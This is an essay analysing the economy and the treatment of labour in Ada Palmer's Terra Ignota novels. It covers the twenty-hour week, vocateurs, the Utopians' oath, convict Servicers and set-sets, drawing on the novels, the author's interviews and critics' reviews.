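# Work, vocation and abundance in Ada Palmer's Terra Ignota

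## The novels and the source of their abundance

Terra Ignota is a series of four science fiction novels by Ada Palmer, a historian of the Renaissance at the University of Chicago. The first, *Too Like the Lightning*, came out in 2016. *Seven Surrenders* and *The Will to Battle* followed in 2017, and *Perhaps the Stars* completed the series in 2021. The story opens in 2454, as three centuries of world peace are about to end. By then people live to about 150, can reach anywhere on Earth in roughly two hours, and normally work twenty hours a week. Palmer only partly explains how the world reached this state and how much of the old work has disappeared, and much of the explanation comes from outside the novels.

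Palmer was born in 1981, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Palmer, Ada*, and finished her doctorate at Harvard in 2009. She taught at Texas A&M University until 2014 and then moved to Chicago, according to Locus' *Ada Palmer* (2018). In a 2026 interview with the newsletter sammatey, she said that she became a historian because she wanted to write science fiction and fantasy, and that she finished the first novel in 2008, eight years before it came out. Most of the design of the 2454 economy therefore dates from the mid-2000s. Her training as a historian shows in how she treats working time. UChicago News' *In acclaimed sci-fi novels, Ada Palmer uses history* contrasts her with Star Trek, which carries today's families and working hours into space. Palmer assumes that such recent arrangements are unstable and changes them in her novels.

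Mycroft Canner narrates nearly all of the novels. He is a convict who works for whoever asks him instead of sitting in prison, and he writes up the events of 2454 in an imitation of eighteenth-century prose. In Palmer's *Too Like the Lightning, Chapters 1 and 2* (2016), he asks not to introduce himself, because anyone who knows his name may want to put the book down. Other characters also distrust him. The celebrity athlete Sniper narrates one chapter of Palmer's *Seven Surrenders* (2017) and tells readers that Mycroft lied to them about his standing among his fellow convicts.

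Palmer made her narrator openly unreliable on purpose. In *Archive for Ada's Fiction*, a run of posts from her blog, she explains that such a narrator makes people read more critically, and that she can have other characters confirm the facts she wants readers to trust. His opinions are not hers. When a reader asked in 2018 whether she shared the books' reverence for great leaders, she answered, in Ex Urbe's *From Ada's AMA*, that the plot deliberately undermines that reverence, because public fear and outrage end up dragging the leaders along.

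Mycroft's bias is less of an obstacle to understanding the economy, because the fullest descriptions of the machinery come from Palmer's own answers to readers ("AMA" stands for "ask me anything"). But those answers record what she had in mind, and some of that never got into the text. In 2018, for example, she told readers that one character's spectacular roast is cloned hummingbird, but that she hadn't yet managed to fit the detail into a book.

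### Cars, Hives and bash'es

Mycroft dates the modern world from 2073, when a craft named Mukta circled the globe in 4.2 hours. By his day, a network of self-driving flying cars lets people commute anywhere on the planet. In Track of Words' *AUTHOR INTERVIEW* (2021), Palmer repeats her stock example of someone who lives in the Bahamas, works in Tokyo and has a lunch meeting in Paris. After a generation or two of such travel, it no longer made sense to tie citizenship to birthplace. People now choose a nation when they come of age, and they live under its laws and pay its taxes even if their neighbors or housemates have chosen differently.

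These nations by choice are called Hives. The seven are the Humanists, Cousins, Masons, Mitsubishi, Europeans, Gordian and the Utopians, whose members devote themselves to reaching the stars and conquering death. People who join none are called Hiveless. The name "Hive" has an economic meaning. In Palmer's *Too Like the Lightning, Chapter 4* (2016), Mycroft credits it to a founding hero, Thomas Carlyle, who in 2130 reworked an old comparison of the ant, the spider and the honeybee. Carlyle's ant was the corporation, which strips land and people to hoard wealth. His spider was the geographic nation, and his honeybee, which makes something useful out of what it gathers, was the Hive. Mycroft reveres Carlyle and tells this as a victory. Whatever became of the corporation, commerce still thrives in the Mitsubishi capital, where Mycroft lands a paragraph later among skyscrapers lit up with advertising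 and trade.

Palmer told sammatey that the need to find a job there and relocate, rather than travel, stops people today from choosing a country. In 2454 the cars mean that nobody needs to relocate for a job. This also frees people to live with whomever they like, and most live in a bash', a household of people who have chosen one another as family (from the Japanese *ibasho*). Carlyle Foster, a spiritual counselor and one of the central characters, belongs to a bash' of mostly teachers, plus a masseur, two mural painters and an oboist. They can each commute to a different continent and be home for dinner.

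### The kitchen tree and the meatmaker

Food gets little attention in the novels. Palmer calls it "very backgrounded" in her 2022 post *Terra Ignota AMA Questions*, which describes the equipment piece by piece.

The kitchen tree is genetically engineered and grafted together from many plants, and it stands under a glass roof in the home. It has far more fruiting branches than it uses at once. About a month ahead, someone in the household uses a control panel to select what they would like to eat. The panel then sends more liquid and nutrients to some parts of the tree and less to others, and releases hormones that make the chosen branches bloom and fruit. Some of the leaves are herbs, such as mint and basil, and the lower part can grow edible roots. For snacking fruit, the tree has a default seasonal program, which people adjust or override.

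The tree makes better use of sunlight than any natural plant. During photosynthesis, rubisco, the enzyme that should capture carbon dioxide, sometimes captures oxygen instead, which wastes energy. Palmer supposes that genetic engineers have fixed this flaw, and guesses that the fix would more than double a plant's energy efficiency. Sunlight alone still can't produce as much as a household wants to pick, so an injector feeds the tree extra nutrients from a powder that people buy, an algae tank at home, or both.

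The meatmaker works faster. It holds a database of cell structures, clones the cells it needs and prints them into tissue over a few hours, so a cook has to plan ahead about as much as with a bread machine. It uses a powder of protein and fat made mostly from farmed legumes, which the algae tank can supplement. Users can choose cells and structure separately, for example to print tortoise meat with the marbling of a ribeye steak. A few meats need additives. Squid contains so much cholesterol that a household printing a lot of it may have to buy an extra additive pouch, which Palmer compares to a printer running out of yellow ink. The machine can also make milk, though some people still prefer milk from cows.

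Households still buy grain, beans and lentils, because growing staples at home would take about as much nutrient as it yields. They also buy the powders, any fruit or vegetables they forgot to program, and finished foods like bread, cheese and sausage.

Palmer said she invented the tree to reduce waste. In 2018 she pointed out that fruit grown in the kitchen doesn't spoil on the road, and she told sammatey that today's produce trade throws most of its goods away in transit or in shops. It seems fair to infer that far fewer people in 2454 pick, pack, truck and shelve fresh food, but this saves labor only in the last stretch of the supply chain. The tree and the meatmaker turn feed into better food, and most of the feed still comes from farms. Palmer doesn't say how many people work on them. I expect the invention most responsible for plenty in her account is the enzyme repair, which she gives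 to every crop in the world and not just to the trees.

### Robots, and the work that stays out of sight

There is much less evidence about household robots. In a 2016 conversation with Walton for the magazine Strange Horizons about the bright futures of older science fiction, Palmer named "helpful robots", flying cars and glass towers among the classic features she had wanted to bring back, but she didn't list the robots' chores. She made her broadest statement on labor the same year in Scientific American's *A Utopia with Caveats*, where she said that advanced technology is making "nonintellectually stimulating labor unnecessary".

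The novels don't fully support that. The cast list of *Seven Surrenders* includes a housekeeper. In the first book, a woman named Thisbe records Mycroft's hours as cleaning when he has been minding a child, a lie that would fool nobody if people had stopped cleaning for one another. Perhaps machines do most of the housework and people do the rest, or perhaps the housekeeper loves the job.

Palmer deliberately leaves such technology vague. If she writes only "a flying car", she explains, every reader pictures one that looks plausible, but if she adds turbines, someone who knows about engines stops believing in it. Details also age badly. She recalls a story in which a space explorer lights her way with a blank phone screen, which dates it to the few years before phones had flashlights. The thin description of robots is therefore only weak evidence that they do little, and it is no evidence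 that they do everything.

### Is it post-scarcity?

"Post-scarcity" describes a condition in which basic goods are so plentiful that few people must work to obtain them. The world of 2454 comes close to this with food. Pacific Standard's *Why Read a Utopian Novel in 2017?* (2017) says that everyone has enough to eat, and Chicago magazine describes poverty and disease as all but gone. Palmer's wording is a little more careful. She told Walton that her future is "better on poverty", and in *Perhaps the Stars Essay Roundup plus AMA best-of* (late 2021) she credits it with "general prosperity".

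Money, though, has clearly survived. Hives collect taxes. When Foster discovers a boy who can bring toys to life, Thisbe suspects him of wanting gold, diamonds and introductions to the rich. Mycroft remarks that a convict's uniform makes most people think of murder for profit, and that the law strips convicts of the right to property, a punishment that would mean little if nobody else owned anything. Sniper mentions that Mycroft once prostituted himself to wealthy clients to raise money for other convicts. Neither narrator is fully reliable, but these remarks are made in passing, agree with each other, and fit what Palmer says in her own voice about shopping.

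Foster's reply to Thisbe, by contrast, is weak evidence that the average person doesn't worry about money. He is baffled that anyone would think of it at such a moment, but he is a spiritual counselor who has just seen a miracle.

Running short of produce is a minor problem that happens when somebody programs the kitchen tree badly, but the shortage of land is more serious. Palmer lists "tension over land and rents" among the flaws of her world, and in 2018 she mentioned that the Greenpeace faction of the Mitsubishi owns a lot of land in North America. Limited space also affects how people produce food at home. An algae tank doesn't fit in a small apartment, and the size of a kitchen tree depends partly on the size of the home, so people with less space presumably buy more of their feed. Some apartment buildings reduce this difference with a tank whose output all residents share.

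In her answers about food and utopia, Palmer gives no wage or rent and doesn't say whether a Hive supports members who do no work, so it is unclear whether people work their twenty hours because they need the pay or because they would rather not be idle. Food is abundant, but land is still scarce and people still pay for both, so "post-scarcity" is too strong a label for the whole economy.

### A deliberate mixture

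Palmer expects and hopes that readers will disagree about whether this world is a utopia. She says she deliberately made it a mixture of good and bad. The good features she lists are the short working week, long lives, peace, prosperity, the freedom to choose a government and the chance to live with one's friends. The bad ones are censorship, severe limits on religion, an odd silence about gender, political strife and the trouble over rents. She wanted this future to strike us the way our present would strike Voltaire or Diderot, as much better in some ways, baffling in others and depressingly familiar in places.

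Palmer also distinguishes the noun "utopia" from the adjective "utopian". She told Walton that a true utopia is a place like Thomas More's island, where the world itself is the centerpiece and never changes. Her own imagined world does change, and she calls it a "pretty good future with some flaws".

In the novels, people give up freedoms more for peace than for abundance. Palmer told Scientific American that her future had to ban religion and bring back censorship to stop wars. She doesn't present people's food or free time as a result of giving up freedom of speech. When she explains a material success, she tends to credit effort. The climate, for example, got worse, then improved after people worked hard on it. She said she would live in this future but would want to change it, and that a 150-year life would leave her plenty of time to campaign for free speech.

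## Chosen work: the twenty-hour week, vocateurs and the Utopians

One of the fullest descriptions of the working week comes late in *Seven Surrenders*, when Vivien Ancelet, a politician trying to head off a revolution, asks the public to imagine showing the world of 2454 to an ancient king. Ancelet says the king would weep with envy at what even the humblest person has: a house warm in winter and cool in summer, devices that do the work of a thousand servants, a free choice of household and laws, and satisfying work that takes only twenty hours a week. People can spend the rest of their time on music, books, travel and food. In *Terra Ignota. Marksizm kosmiczny jako marksizm apofatyczny* (2021), the literary scholar Agnieszka Urbańczyk suggests reading the speech as a creed of liberalism and attributes the short week to automation.

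Ancelet has a reason to flatter the system, but Cornel Mason, Emperor of the Masons, gives the same figure in the same novel while weeping in the rain. He says vocateurs earn respect by doing the work they love, while everyone else puts in "their twenty hours" and plays for most of their lives. He adds that people now measure success by happiness instead of wealth. This doesn't comfort him, because he thinks a world that has everything it wanted has stopped trying to improve.

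Both men are rulers describing other people's lives. Matt Hilliard, who reviewed the second and third novels for Strange Horizons, complains that the only ordinary people Mycroft shows are criminals and angry mobs. Readers therefore hear about people who work twenty hours a week and go home, but hardly get to know any of them.

The novels show how strange a longer working week looks to people in 2454. Kat Typer studies the late nineteenth-century scientists who tried to measure ghosts with meters. Kat theorizes that they were trying to think like moderns while living through premodern levels of trauma, caused partly by incompetent medicine and working weeks that were "not yet humane".

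Suicide is the most common cause of death in *Too Like the Lightning* because other causes have become rare, so its rank isn't evidence that so much free time makes people miserable. In 2018 a reader asked Palmer whether the suicide rate had gone up or other deaths had become rarer, and she confirmed the second explanation. Ex Urbe's record of the session quotes her as saying "all other causes are now rare". Violence is rare too. Mycroft passes on a police warning about trackers, the earpieces that call for help when the wearer panics, and reports that 118 killings in the previous year happened after someone talked the victim into canceling the call. That figure leaves out other kinds of killing, but it is tiny for a whole planet.

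Palmer also described how the Hives regard suicide. Cousins see it as a social problem, Masons as a betrayal of the Empire, Utopians as a tragic failure, and Humanists as a rational choice that is still a tragic waste. None of these descriptions mentions leisure or boredom, so they don't support the idea that a short working week leads to despair.

### Vokers

A vocateur, or voker, is someone whose work is a passion at all hours of the day. Every Hive has vokers, in all sorts of jobs. Urbańczyk notes that they work beyond the normal week out of a calling rather than need, and that others hold them in enormous esteem.

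Carlyle Foster fits the description well. Foster is a sensayer, a spiritual counselor who discusses religion privately with people in a world that forbids them to discuss it in groups. In Palmer's opening chapters, Thisbe proposes to wipe Foster's memory of the living toys with a pill. Mycroft stops her, saying, "Sensayers live for metaphysics, Thisbe, it's what they are." His objection depends on the idea of a vocateur, though he doesn't use the word. Taking this memory from Foster would be worse than taking it from someone who merely earned a living as a counselor.

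Thisbe belongs to the household that guards the computer system running the flying cars, a duty its members have passed down for almost four centuries. She also makes movies. *Seven Surrenders* calls this second kind of work an "avocation" and defines it as another great occupation that draws people away from their vocation. The other examples are a musician sidetracked by acting and a teacher sidetracked by politics. In everyday English an avocation is usually just a hobby. Palmer's definition treats the second occupation as important too, and is closer to the Latin root, which means a calling away.

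Inherited work also limits people's choices. Thisbe's housemate Cato Weeksbooth is a scientist who dreams of joining the Utopians but has had to join a different Hive. He has a vocation in a society that honors vocations, yet his household's duties keep him from following it where he wants to. His situation is one example of the consequences of hereditary households, which Palmer said in 2016 are a subject of the first part of the story.

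She made that remark to Marissa Lingen, a writer of short fiction, who published their interview on her blog, mrissa, in May 2016. Lingen asked whether Palmer was a "dual-vocateur" with separate callings in history and fiction. Palmer began by saying that English speakers already have the phrase "day job", but that it implies the job is unimportant and isn't "the real you". She has friends who love their jobs, do them very well and are still happy to stop when they clock out. She wanted words that make both ways of relating to work sound good and worthy of respect.

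The novels' characters are slightly less even-handed than Palmer. The Emperor mentions respect only when he talks about the vokers, and there is no equally flattering word for people who stop at twenty hours, whose reward is time. Since the 2170s, people have dressed to show strangers their Hive, work and hobbies at a glance, so anyone who takes little interest in work has less to show. Palmer's statement to Lingen is best read as describing what she hoped the word would do for readers.

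Palmer told Lingen that she introduces herself as both a historian and a writer, and that the two are parts of one vocation. Both grew out of reading dead authors. Petrarch, the fourteenth-century Italian poet, is her example. He wrote letters to Cicero and Seneca more than a thousand years after they died, and then one to Posterity. As a historian, Palmer studies such letters and shares them with students. But she also felt that Petrarch wanted an answer, which she gives in her fiction.

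Palmer showed the same attitude more lightly in 2018, when a reader asked if she would go with the goddess Athena to help build Plato's Republic, as people do in Jo Walton's novels. She said she would be torn, because she was doing important work here, but that she would go anyway and spend her time there persuading Athena to help with a more important project.

Palmer would like the word "voker" to catch on outside her books. Asked about a possible television series, she said in her blog archive that the story is far too complicated to adapt well. But she thought a series would do a lot of good if it spread the idea of choosing one's citizenship and the words "bash'" and "voker", "even if the rest of it were atrociously bad".

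### What the Utopians swear

The Utopians require their members to work as vokers do. They are the smallest Hive, their capital is on the Moon, and their largest project is to make Mars habitable. Urbańczyk writes that all Utopians are vokers and that they do many different jobs, though other people picture them mainly as scientists and artists.

Everyone who joins Utopia swears an oath, which appears in *The Will to Battle*. New members give up the right to complacency and vow to take only as much leisure as they need to stay productive, treating health, happiness, rest and play as means and not as ends. In exchange for Utopia providing for their needs, they promise to devote all their labor to a shared effort to lead humanity away from death and toward the stars.

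The clause about leisure sets no number of hours, and it requires as much rest as good work needs. A Utopian who skips sleep for a week and then makes mistakes has broken the vow in spirit, just like one who idles. Someone who does their best work in twenty hours a week and needs the remaining time to recover could keep the oath on an ordinary schedule. But unlike most people in 2454, a Utopian may not stop working just because they would rather be playing.

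The last clause also makes clear that Utopia supports its members but admits only people who have pledged their work to it. Palmer leaves the link between work and support vague in the wider economy. The pledge gives the Hive an unusual kind of power, and Urbańczyk observes that its most serious political weapon is the general strike. Urbańczyk also finds that its loose, leaderless government comes closest to anarcho-syndicalism, the tradition in which workers' associations run society without a state.

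Keeping such an oath is difficult in a pleasant world, so the Utopians use technology to remind themselves what is wrong with it. Their visors mark anything they could repair or improve. In *Seven Surrenders*, a Utopian lists stains, litter, blank walls waiting for art, subjects for research, dangers to health and clumsy machines. They call it their "Infinite To-Do List". One Utopian explains that they would be unlikely to work so hard for their utopias if they let themselves believe these were already real.

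That plural matters to Urbańczyk. Each Utopian wears a coat that displays the surroundings as its owner imagines them. One coat shows a palace as a city in space, and another shows the same palace as a ruin in a swamp full of strange creatures. She argues that the Utopians all refuse to accept the present and want to leave Earth, but share no plan for what should come next. They haven't agreed on how people will live on Mars. She compares this with "apophatic" theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not, and with the novelist China Miéville's proposal that Marxists can criticize capitalism without describing its replacement.

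This reading explains how millions of stubborn people can work together without first agreeing on a destination. It also exposes a weakness in the oath, because members promise to treat their own happiness as a means to an end that most of them will never see and no two picture the same way.

### Does comfort breed complacency?

(Spoilers for all four novels follow.)

The case against comfort in *Seven Surrenders* is partly that it makes people fear large changes, including those that would help them. The Emperor says that every life can now be a good one, for the first time in history, and that everyone secretly worries that this is fragile. It might collapse if life expectancy rises too fast, or if researchers learn to upload minds into computers. Only the Utopians still think the future matters more than the present, and even they may be weakening. Mirai Feynman, for example, would rather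 stay at home with a bash' and children than study the first ants on Mars.

In a passage that Urbańczyk quotes, Cato complains that schools teach science only as a way to make useful things. The world has had plastic bags, comfortable chairs and flying cars for centuries, he says, and they work well enough that nobody tries to replace them with anything better. People only want them cheaper or with more games.

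Apollo Mojave, a Utopian, draws a much more violent conclusion. He expects the other Hives to unite against Utopia in about 250 years, when the next stage of the work on Mars is finished, because they won't let the minority they most distrust own a new world. He thinks humanity might outgrow such envy in a thousand years, but not in 250. His friends the Mardis theorize that wars are most terrible when they follow a long peace and a lot of technological change, and when commanders know little about modern fighting. All three problems get worse the longer the world waits, so if war is certain, an early one should do less damage.

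Apollo thinks the early war would also help people settle Mars. Life there will be miserable, and people with perfect lives at home won't volunteer for it. Someone who knew him recalls his belief that "we need suffering to create people capable of enduring suffering". He asks whether a person would destroy a better world to save this one, and then, in what the speaker calls the real question, whether they would destroy this world to save a better one.

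The first version is a charge against everyone who protects the comfort of 2454, since by blocking change they may be giving up a better future without noticing. It also applies to the novels' secret group of assassins, who have killed 2,204 people over 244 years to keep the peace. The second version is a charge against Apollo himself, who would have to kill living people for the sake of a world that doesn't exist yet.

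Ancelet gives the main reply. In his speech, he tells people not to be misled because one Hive calls itself Utopia, since the real utopia is the world they already live in. He doesn't claim that this world is finished, and he wants calm, slow change that keeps the good parts and repairs the bad ones. He and Apollo therefore disagree about whether anyone may risk what people already have. Apollo's argument depends on two predictions, that war over Mars is unavoidable and that comfortable people can't become pioneers. The Utopians are evidence against the second, since they grew up in the same peace as everyone else and have been working on Mars since the 2170s.

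### The test in Perhaps the Stars

War breaks out in 2454, centuries before Apollo's deadline. According to Urbańczyk, whose article came out before the final novel, the Utopians act first by destroying or locking away anything that could serve as a weapon of mass destruction. They then suffer the first attack of the war. This partly supports Apollo's fear that the other Hives would turn on Utopia, but the Utopians' effort to remove these weapons also suggests that they care about more than Mars.

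The war in *Perhaps the Stars* lacks the heroes Apollo expected. Hilliard points out in a review of the novel that its narrators don't fight and that Palmer never shows the fighting directly. The narrators wait in a cut-off neighborhood for news while people they know die and the fighting wrecks machinery that will take decades to replace. Hilliard calls this a picture of war as a degraded way of living and a failure of all sides. The new order makes sensible changes to the Hives, but Hilliard finds them surprisingly small after such a catastrophe. If the war did lead to a better world, the changes visible by the end look a lot like Ancelet's slow reform.

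The novel also gives the Utopians a serious rival over humanity's future in Gordian, the Hive devoted to psychology. Gordian thinks humanity should study the brain until people can live on without their bodies, perhaps as minds in computers. Hilliard says its leader, Felix Faust, argues this very well. Faust gets help from J.E.D.D. Mason, a young man who believes he is the God of another universe and who regards distance as a kind of pain because it separates people. If he is right, spreading humanity across the galaxy would cause enormous suffering.

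Hilliard then offers an unfriendly reading of the Utopians, which the novel leaves open. On this view, they are a tiny minority who failed to persuade anyone that Mars matters and are secretly making other people's lives worse so that the project can succeed. Mycroft adores them, so he would probably play this down. This objection is stronger than the complaint that Utopians work too hard, because an oath can commit the people who swear it to a life of effort but gives them no right to sacrifice anyone else's comfort.

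Urbańczyk is more sympathetic, but she also admits that the project looks wasteful. At the start of the series, Earth faces no climate disaster or resource shortage that would force anyone to leave. The Utopians still spend centuries of labor on another planet. In *The Will to Battle* they put on a fireworks display that burns oxygen generations had worked to produce, and they broadcast it from Mars during an Olympic Games that people see as the last hope for peace. Urbańczyk treats the display as a purely symbolic gesture, one that is hard to reconcile with a picture of the Utopians as people who think only about output.

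### Rest as an end in itself

Diogenes, the ancient Greek Cynic, would have rejected the oath completely. Mycroft says that he and his companion Saladin grew up with Diogenes as their "childhood mentor", presumably through books. Diogenes held that honor, wealth and success are artificial, and that chasing them makes people unhappy. When Alexander the Great offered him anything he wanted, he asked only that the king stop blocking the sunlight so that he could go on reading. A Cynic would consider lying in the sun with a book to be the good life already, while a Utopian would need to get something useful out of it.

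Neither side can easily refute the other. The Utopians can point out that somebody had to write the book, and that Diogenes did nothing to keep later readers from dying of disease. Diogenes could reply that people who rest only so they can work more never reach what the work was for. The oath puts that goal in the distant future, and Mycroft says that nobody can hope to follow the Utopians to the infinity they aim at. He asks only to learn whether they will take the first step to the stars.

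Readers divide along similar lines. Palmer told Lingen that the usual question in her circle is "What Hive would you be if you weren't a Utopian?" She clearly would choose Utopia herself, and she said almost all her friends would too, since most of them love science fiction as much as she does. Several were torn, though, and thought they would reluctantly join the Cousins, who devote themselves to caring for others. In a comment under the interview, a reader called whswhs rejected Utopia for lack of a "work-focused personality", citing the time spent writing the comment as evidence.

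Palmer didn't answer that comment on the page, but she had already told Lingen that she never tries to assign people to Hives. She considers the choice so personal that making it for someone would invade their privacy.

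## Imposed work: convict Servicers and children raised as computers

Palmer wrote in *The Dystopian Question and Minorities of One* (2017) that choice is the defining feature of the Hive system, though she admits that for some people, such as Cato Weeksbooth, the choice is less free than we would wish. But choosing a government is different from choosing a job, and two groups in the novels do work that other people picked for them. Servicers are convicts who labor for the public instead of going to prison. Set-sets are people whose guardians raised them from early childhood to work as human computers.

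### Working for meals

Palmer summarized the rules for Servicers in her 2016 conversation with Walton. Courts make people Servicers for life if they have committed very serious crimes but don't endanger the public. Servicers travel around, sleep in public dormitories and own nothing. They earn their meals by doing whatever a free citizen asks, such as raking a lawn or programming a computer. In Palmer's opening chapters, Mycroft adds that the program dates from the twenty-second century and that convicts also forfeit home, bash' and rest.

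Mycroft's jobs vary a lot. On the first day of the story he looks after a child, helps investigate a theft and answers a summons from the Mitsubishi, who sometimes put him to work in their computer lab. The blogger Catherine Brewer, who had read the first two novels, calls a Servicer's sentence "unpaid life-work" and points out that Mycroft also translates for an emperor and knows nearly everyone in power. His work is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary Servicer's day.

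Mycroft isn't a typical criminal either. He killed seventeen people when he was about seventeen, and Sniper learned only a month after Mycroft's arrest that the state hadn't executed him. Officials have since judged him harmless enough to walk around freely, but when he first meets the sensayer Carlyle Foster, he pins Carlyle to the floor by the throat.

Servicers depend on their employers to remember to feed them. After the Mitsubishi leaders have finished questioning Mycroft, Danaë, the chief director's wife, hands him a lunch box heavy enough to hold sushi. He remarks in Palmer's fourth chapter that his employers often forget to feed him, and that the law allows convicts only the food they earn this way. Sniper, trying to explain why Mycroft is so thin, mentions the "unhealthy slop" that patrons tend to offer. Food is abundant in this world, so if a Servicer goes hungry, it is because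 of this rule.

Servicers have some protection. The first novel's title page lists a Cousins' Commission for the Humane Treatment of Servicers among the bodies that approved publication, and Mycroft has a court-appointed sensayer. But the scene with the Mitsubishi shows how little these protections help him in private. Only the director's inner circle is in the room, and Mycroft recognizes the kind of meeting after which nobody asks about bruises. Nobody hits him, but Danaë strokes his hair as if he were a dog and coaxes him into admitting that he can still fool the police trackers. From then on, she and her husband can send him back to a cell whenever they like.

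The same morning, Carlyle learns that Thisbe falsifies Mycroft's work records and that he is almost one of her family, which gives Carlyle similar power over him. Carlyle takes the half-step back that Mycroft says free people take around the guilty, then smiles and keeps the secret. Mycroft is lucky, because officials can revoke a Servicer's liberty, so anyone who catches one breaking a rule can demand far more than a day's work.

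The narrators disagree about whether this is slavery. Mycroft calls his employers masters. Sniper, in Palmer's second novel, calls him "a self-styled slave in this world which has none". Sniper isn't neutral, having helped prepare blackmail to bring Mycroft under the household's control before finding that he came when called, like a puppy. No rule lets anyone buy or sell a Servicer, which supports Sniper's view. But the law makes Mycroft work for life, at the command of any citizen, without wages or property. He may exaggerate his humility, but he doesn't seem to exaggerate these rules, which match what Palmer told Walton.

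### What Palmer took from Thomas More

Palmer told Walton that she based the Servicer program on an imaginary system of public slavery in the first half of Thomas More's *Utopia*. Mycroft also knows the source, and describes More's convicts as Persians who wandered without homes or property and got food and rest only after a day's work. He asks whether the program's founders were being progressive or backward when they adopted a seven-hundred-year-old system that had never existed. He places More at the start of the fifteenth century, but *Utopia* came out in 1516, so the system was closer to six hundred years old.

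More's own version differs from Palmer's. In *Utopia*, the traveler Raphael Hythloday argues that England should stop hanging thieves, citing the example of an invented people called the Polylerites. Their convicts, mostly thieves, work on public projects by day and are locked up at night. In some districts, private employers can hire them in the marketplace for slightly less than a free worker would cost, which is the closest match to Palmer's program. But the public pays for their food, and friends may bring them extra food. So the requirement that convicts earn each meal separately is Palmer's addition, although Mycroft attributes it to More.

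More's system is crueler in other respects. Employers may whip a slow worker, and a convict who accepts money or touches a weapon faces death. The authorities also cut off a piece of each convict's ear. Mycroft is missing a chunk of his right ear, but he seems to have lost it before his sentence, since people could recognize him by it from old photographs. Palmer may have included it as a joke for readers of More.

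The biggest difference is that Palmer's Servicers serve for life, whereas the Polylerites free some well-behaved convicts every year, so none of them has to give up hope. The answer to Mycroft's question is therefore mixed. More was proposing an alternative to the gallows, and both systems are progress compared with that. Compared with prisoners, Servicers get to go outdoors and do varied work, but prisoners are normally fed without having to find work first, and many eventually go home.

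### Raised to read the traffic

The household that guards the flying-car network includes two set-sets, Eureka Weeksbooth and Sidney Koons. The cast list of *Seven Surrenders* describes them as data analysts, and a later German edition, excerpted by the bookseller Lehmanns, calls them "Cartesian" set-sets. Trained from infancy to take in data through all their senses, they can perceive the movement of the cars directly instead of reading about it on a screen. They can also use this skill to find people, as Eureka did when the authorities had hidden Mycroft among the Servicers.

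A movement called the Nurturists considers such training child abuse because, in their view, it takes away an ordinary childhood and leaves an adult who fits only one kind of life. Defenders reply that set-sets grow up happy and love their work, and that outsiders mistake an unfamiliar life for a ruined one. The dispute once led to riots. In a session recorded on Ex Urbe, Palmer told a reader that she had based the dispute on the Reformation, when Protestants and Catholics kidnapped each other's children. The kidnappers argued that raising a child in the wrong faith was equivalent to murder.

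The comparison flatters neither camp, but it treats both as sincere. A kidnapper who believes a child's soul is in danger sees the crime as a rescue, while the parents see only a stolen child. Asking the child doesn't settle the matter, because whoever raises the child largely determines the answer, whether it comes from a set-set who says "I love my work" or a child who says "I love my church".

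Palmer doesn't present set-sets as less than human. In her interview with mrissa, she spoke of their "seeming inhumanity", which makes it especially easy for other people to treat them as different from themselves. She was discussing her own teachers. The best treated pupils as equals who had a right to know why they were learning something, and the worst treated them like potted plants that needed watering. Both the trainers and the Nurturists could fail to treat set-sets as equals, the trainers by deciding a child's future and the Nurturists by deciding that a grown set-set's opinion doesn't count.

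Like set-sets, several of the main characters had engineered childhoods. Madame D'Arouet, who runs a house in Paris where people live as if it were still the eighteenth century, raised them to suit her plans. Ganymede, the Humanist president, grew up there as a duke, and when he goes to prison he gets sick from tap water and breaks out in a rash from any cloth but silk. Palmer said the scene shows how crippling his upbringing was and why people would compare it to the rearing of set-sets. His case is arguably worse, since Eureka's training at least produced a useful skill.

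### Can a vocation from infancy be a choice?

The simplest defense of set-sets is that nobody chooses a childhood. Parents pick their children's first language and often their first instrument, and we don't usually call a violinist who started at three unfree. Palmer named John Stuart Mill as one inspiration for the upbringing of J.E.D.D. Mason and the essayist Michel de Montaigne as a stronger one, because Montaigne's father had him speak only Latin as a child, hoping to make him an ideal scholar or statesman.

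But both men could later change course. Montaigne learned French and wrote his *Essays* in it. Mill had a breakdown at twenty and revised much of what his father had taught him. It matters whether an adult set-set can do the same. Eureka and Sidney have both joined the Humanists, so the law accepts that they can make a serious decision about their own lives. It is much less clear that Eureka, after a childhood spent learning to sense traffic, could quit and take up music.

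Being happy at work is good evidence that a life is going well, and the Nurturists are wrong if they dismiss it. But it doesn't do much to show that a person chose the work, because the training would produce the same happiness in someone who never had an alternative. A set-set can reasonably count as a vocateur, since the word describes how someone feels about work, regardless of how the feeling began. To say that a set-set chose the work, one would need to know that they could have left and that they understood the alternatives. By the same test, it is hard to say that Thisbe and Cato chose their work, since they inherited the family job even though they had ordinary senses and a wider view of the world.

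### Does everyone else's leisure depend on them?

The most serious objection to this world is that the free majority may work only twenty hours a week because unfree or engineered people do the rest. The novelist Max Gladstone's essay *The Old Dragon But Slept* (2017) is about religion, and the danger he has in mind is faith, but his description of Palmer's characters as "Eloi who have convinced themselves Morlocks do not exist" also fits this objection well. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the Eloi play in the sun while the Morlocks run the machinery underground and come up at night to eat the Eloi.

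Palmer welcomed that essay, and in her reply she described a society that chooses to be blind to its flaws, much as ours hides its poverty and "unfreedoms". She wasn't discussing labor either, and Servicers aren't exactly hidden, since they walk the streets in uniform. Hilliard's argument in Strange Horizons is more relevant. He argues that Mycroft loves this world, writes at the request of its rulers and glosses over its dystopian side. If the economy depended on convict labor, Mycroft might not mention it.

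Palmer didn't tell Walton how many Servicers there are, and Mycroft doesn't say when he introduces the program. A rough calculation suggests that they can't do much of the world's work. Mycroft puts the population at ten billion. If half of them work twenty hours a week, they work 100 billion hours in total. If a Servicer works eighty hours, supplying one percent of that total would take about 12.5 million Servicers, or one person in 800. That is close to the share of people in prison today, but Palmer's world has very little violence, and the program takes only serious offenders whom officials consider safe. Brewer also wonders why people in such a rich world still need to work twenty hours a week, which would be even harder to explain if they had a huge convict workforce.

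The objection is stronger for set-sets, because a few people in key positions can support a great deal, and the Hives and bash'es rely on the cars. But the short work week seems to depend more on machines and cheap food. The novels also show only that set-sets work on the car network, not that it would stop without them.

So the twenty-hour week probably doesn't depend on either group. This answers the economic objection but doesn't excuse the treatment of Servicers. If they contribute so little, the rest of society could feed them whether or not they had worked that day.

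### After the war

Servicers and set-sets are both worse off when *Perhaps the Stars* begins, because war gives people an excuse to settle old grudges. In an excerpt on BingeBooks, the narrator speaks of "Nurturist bigots" and of whoever they are calling set-sets "these days". The phrase suggests that "set-set" has become an insult for other people the Nurturists dislike, and the narrator plainly opposes the Nurturists.

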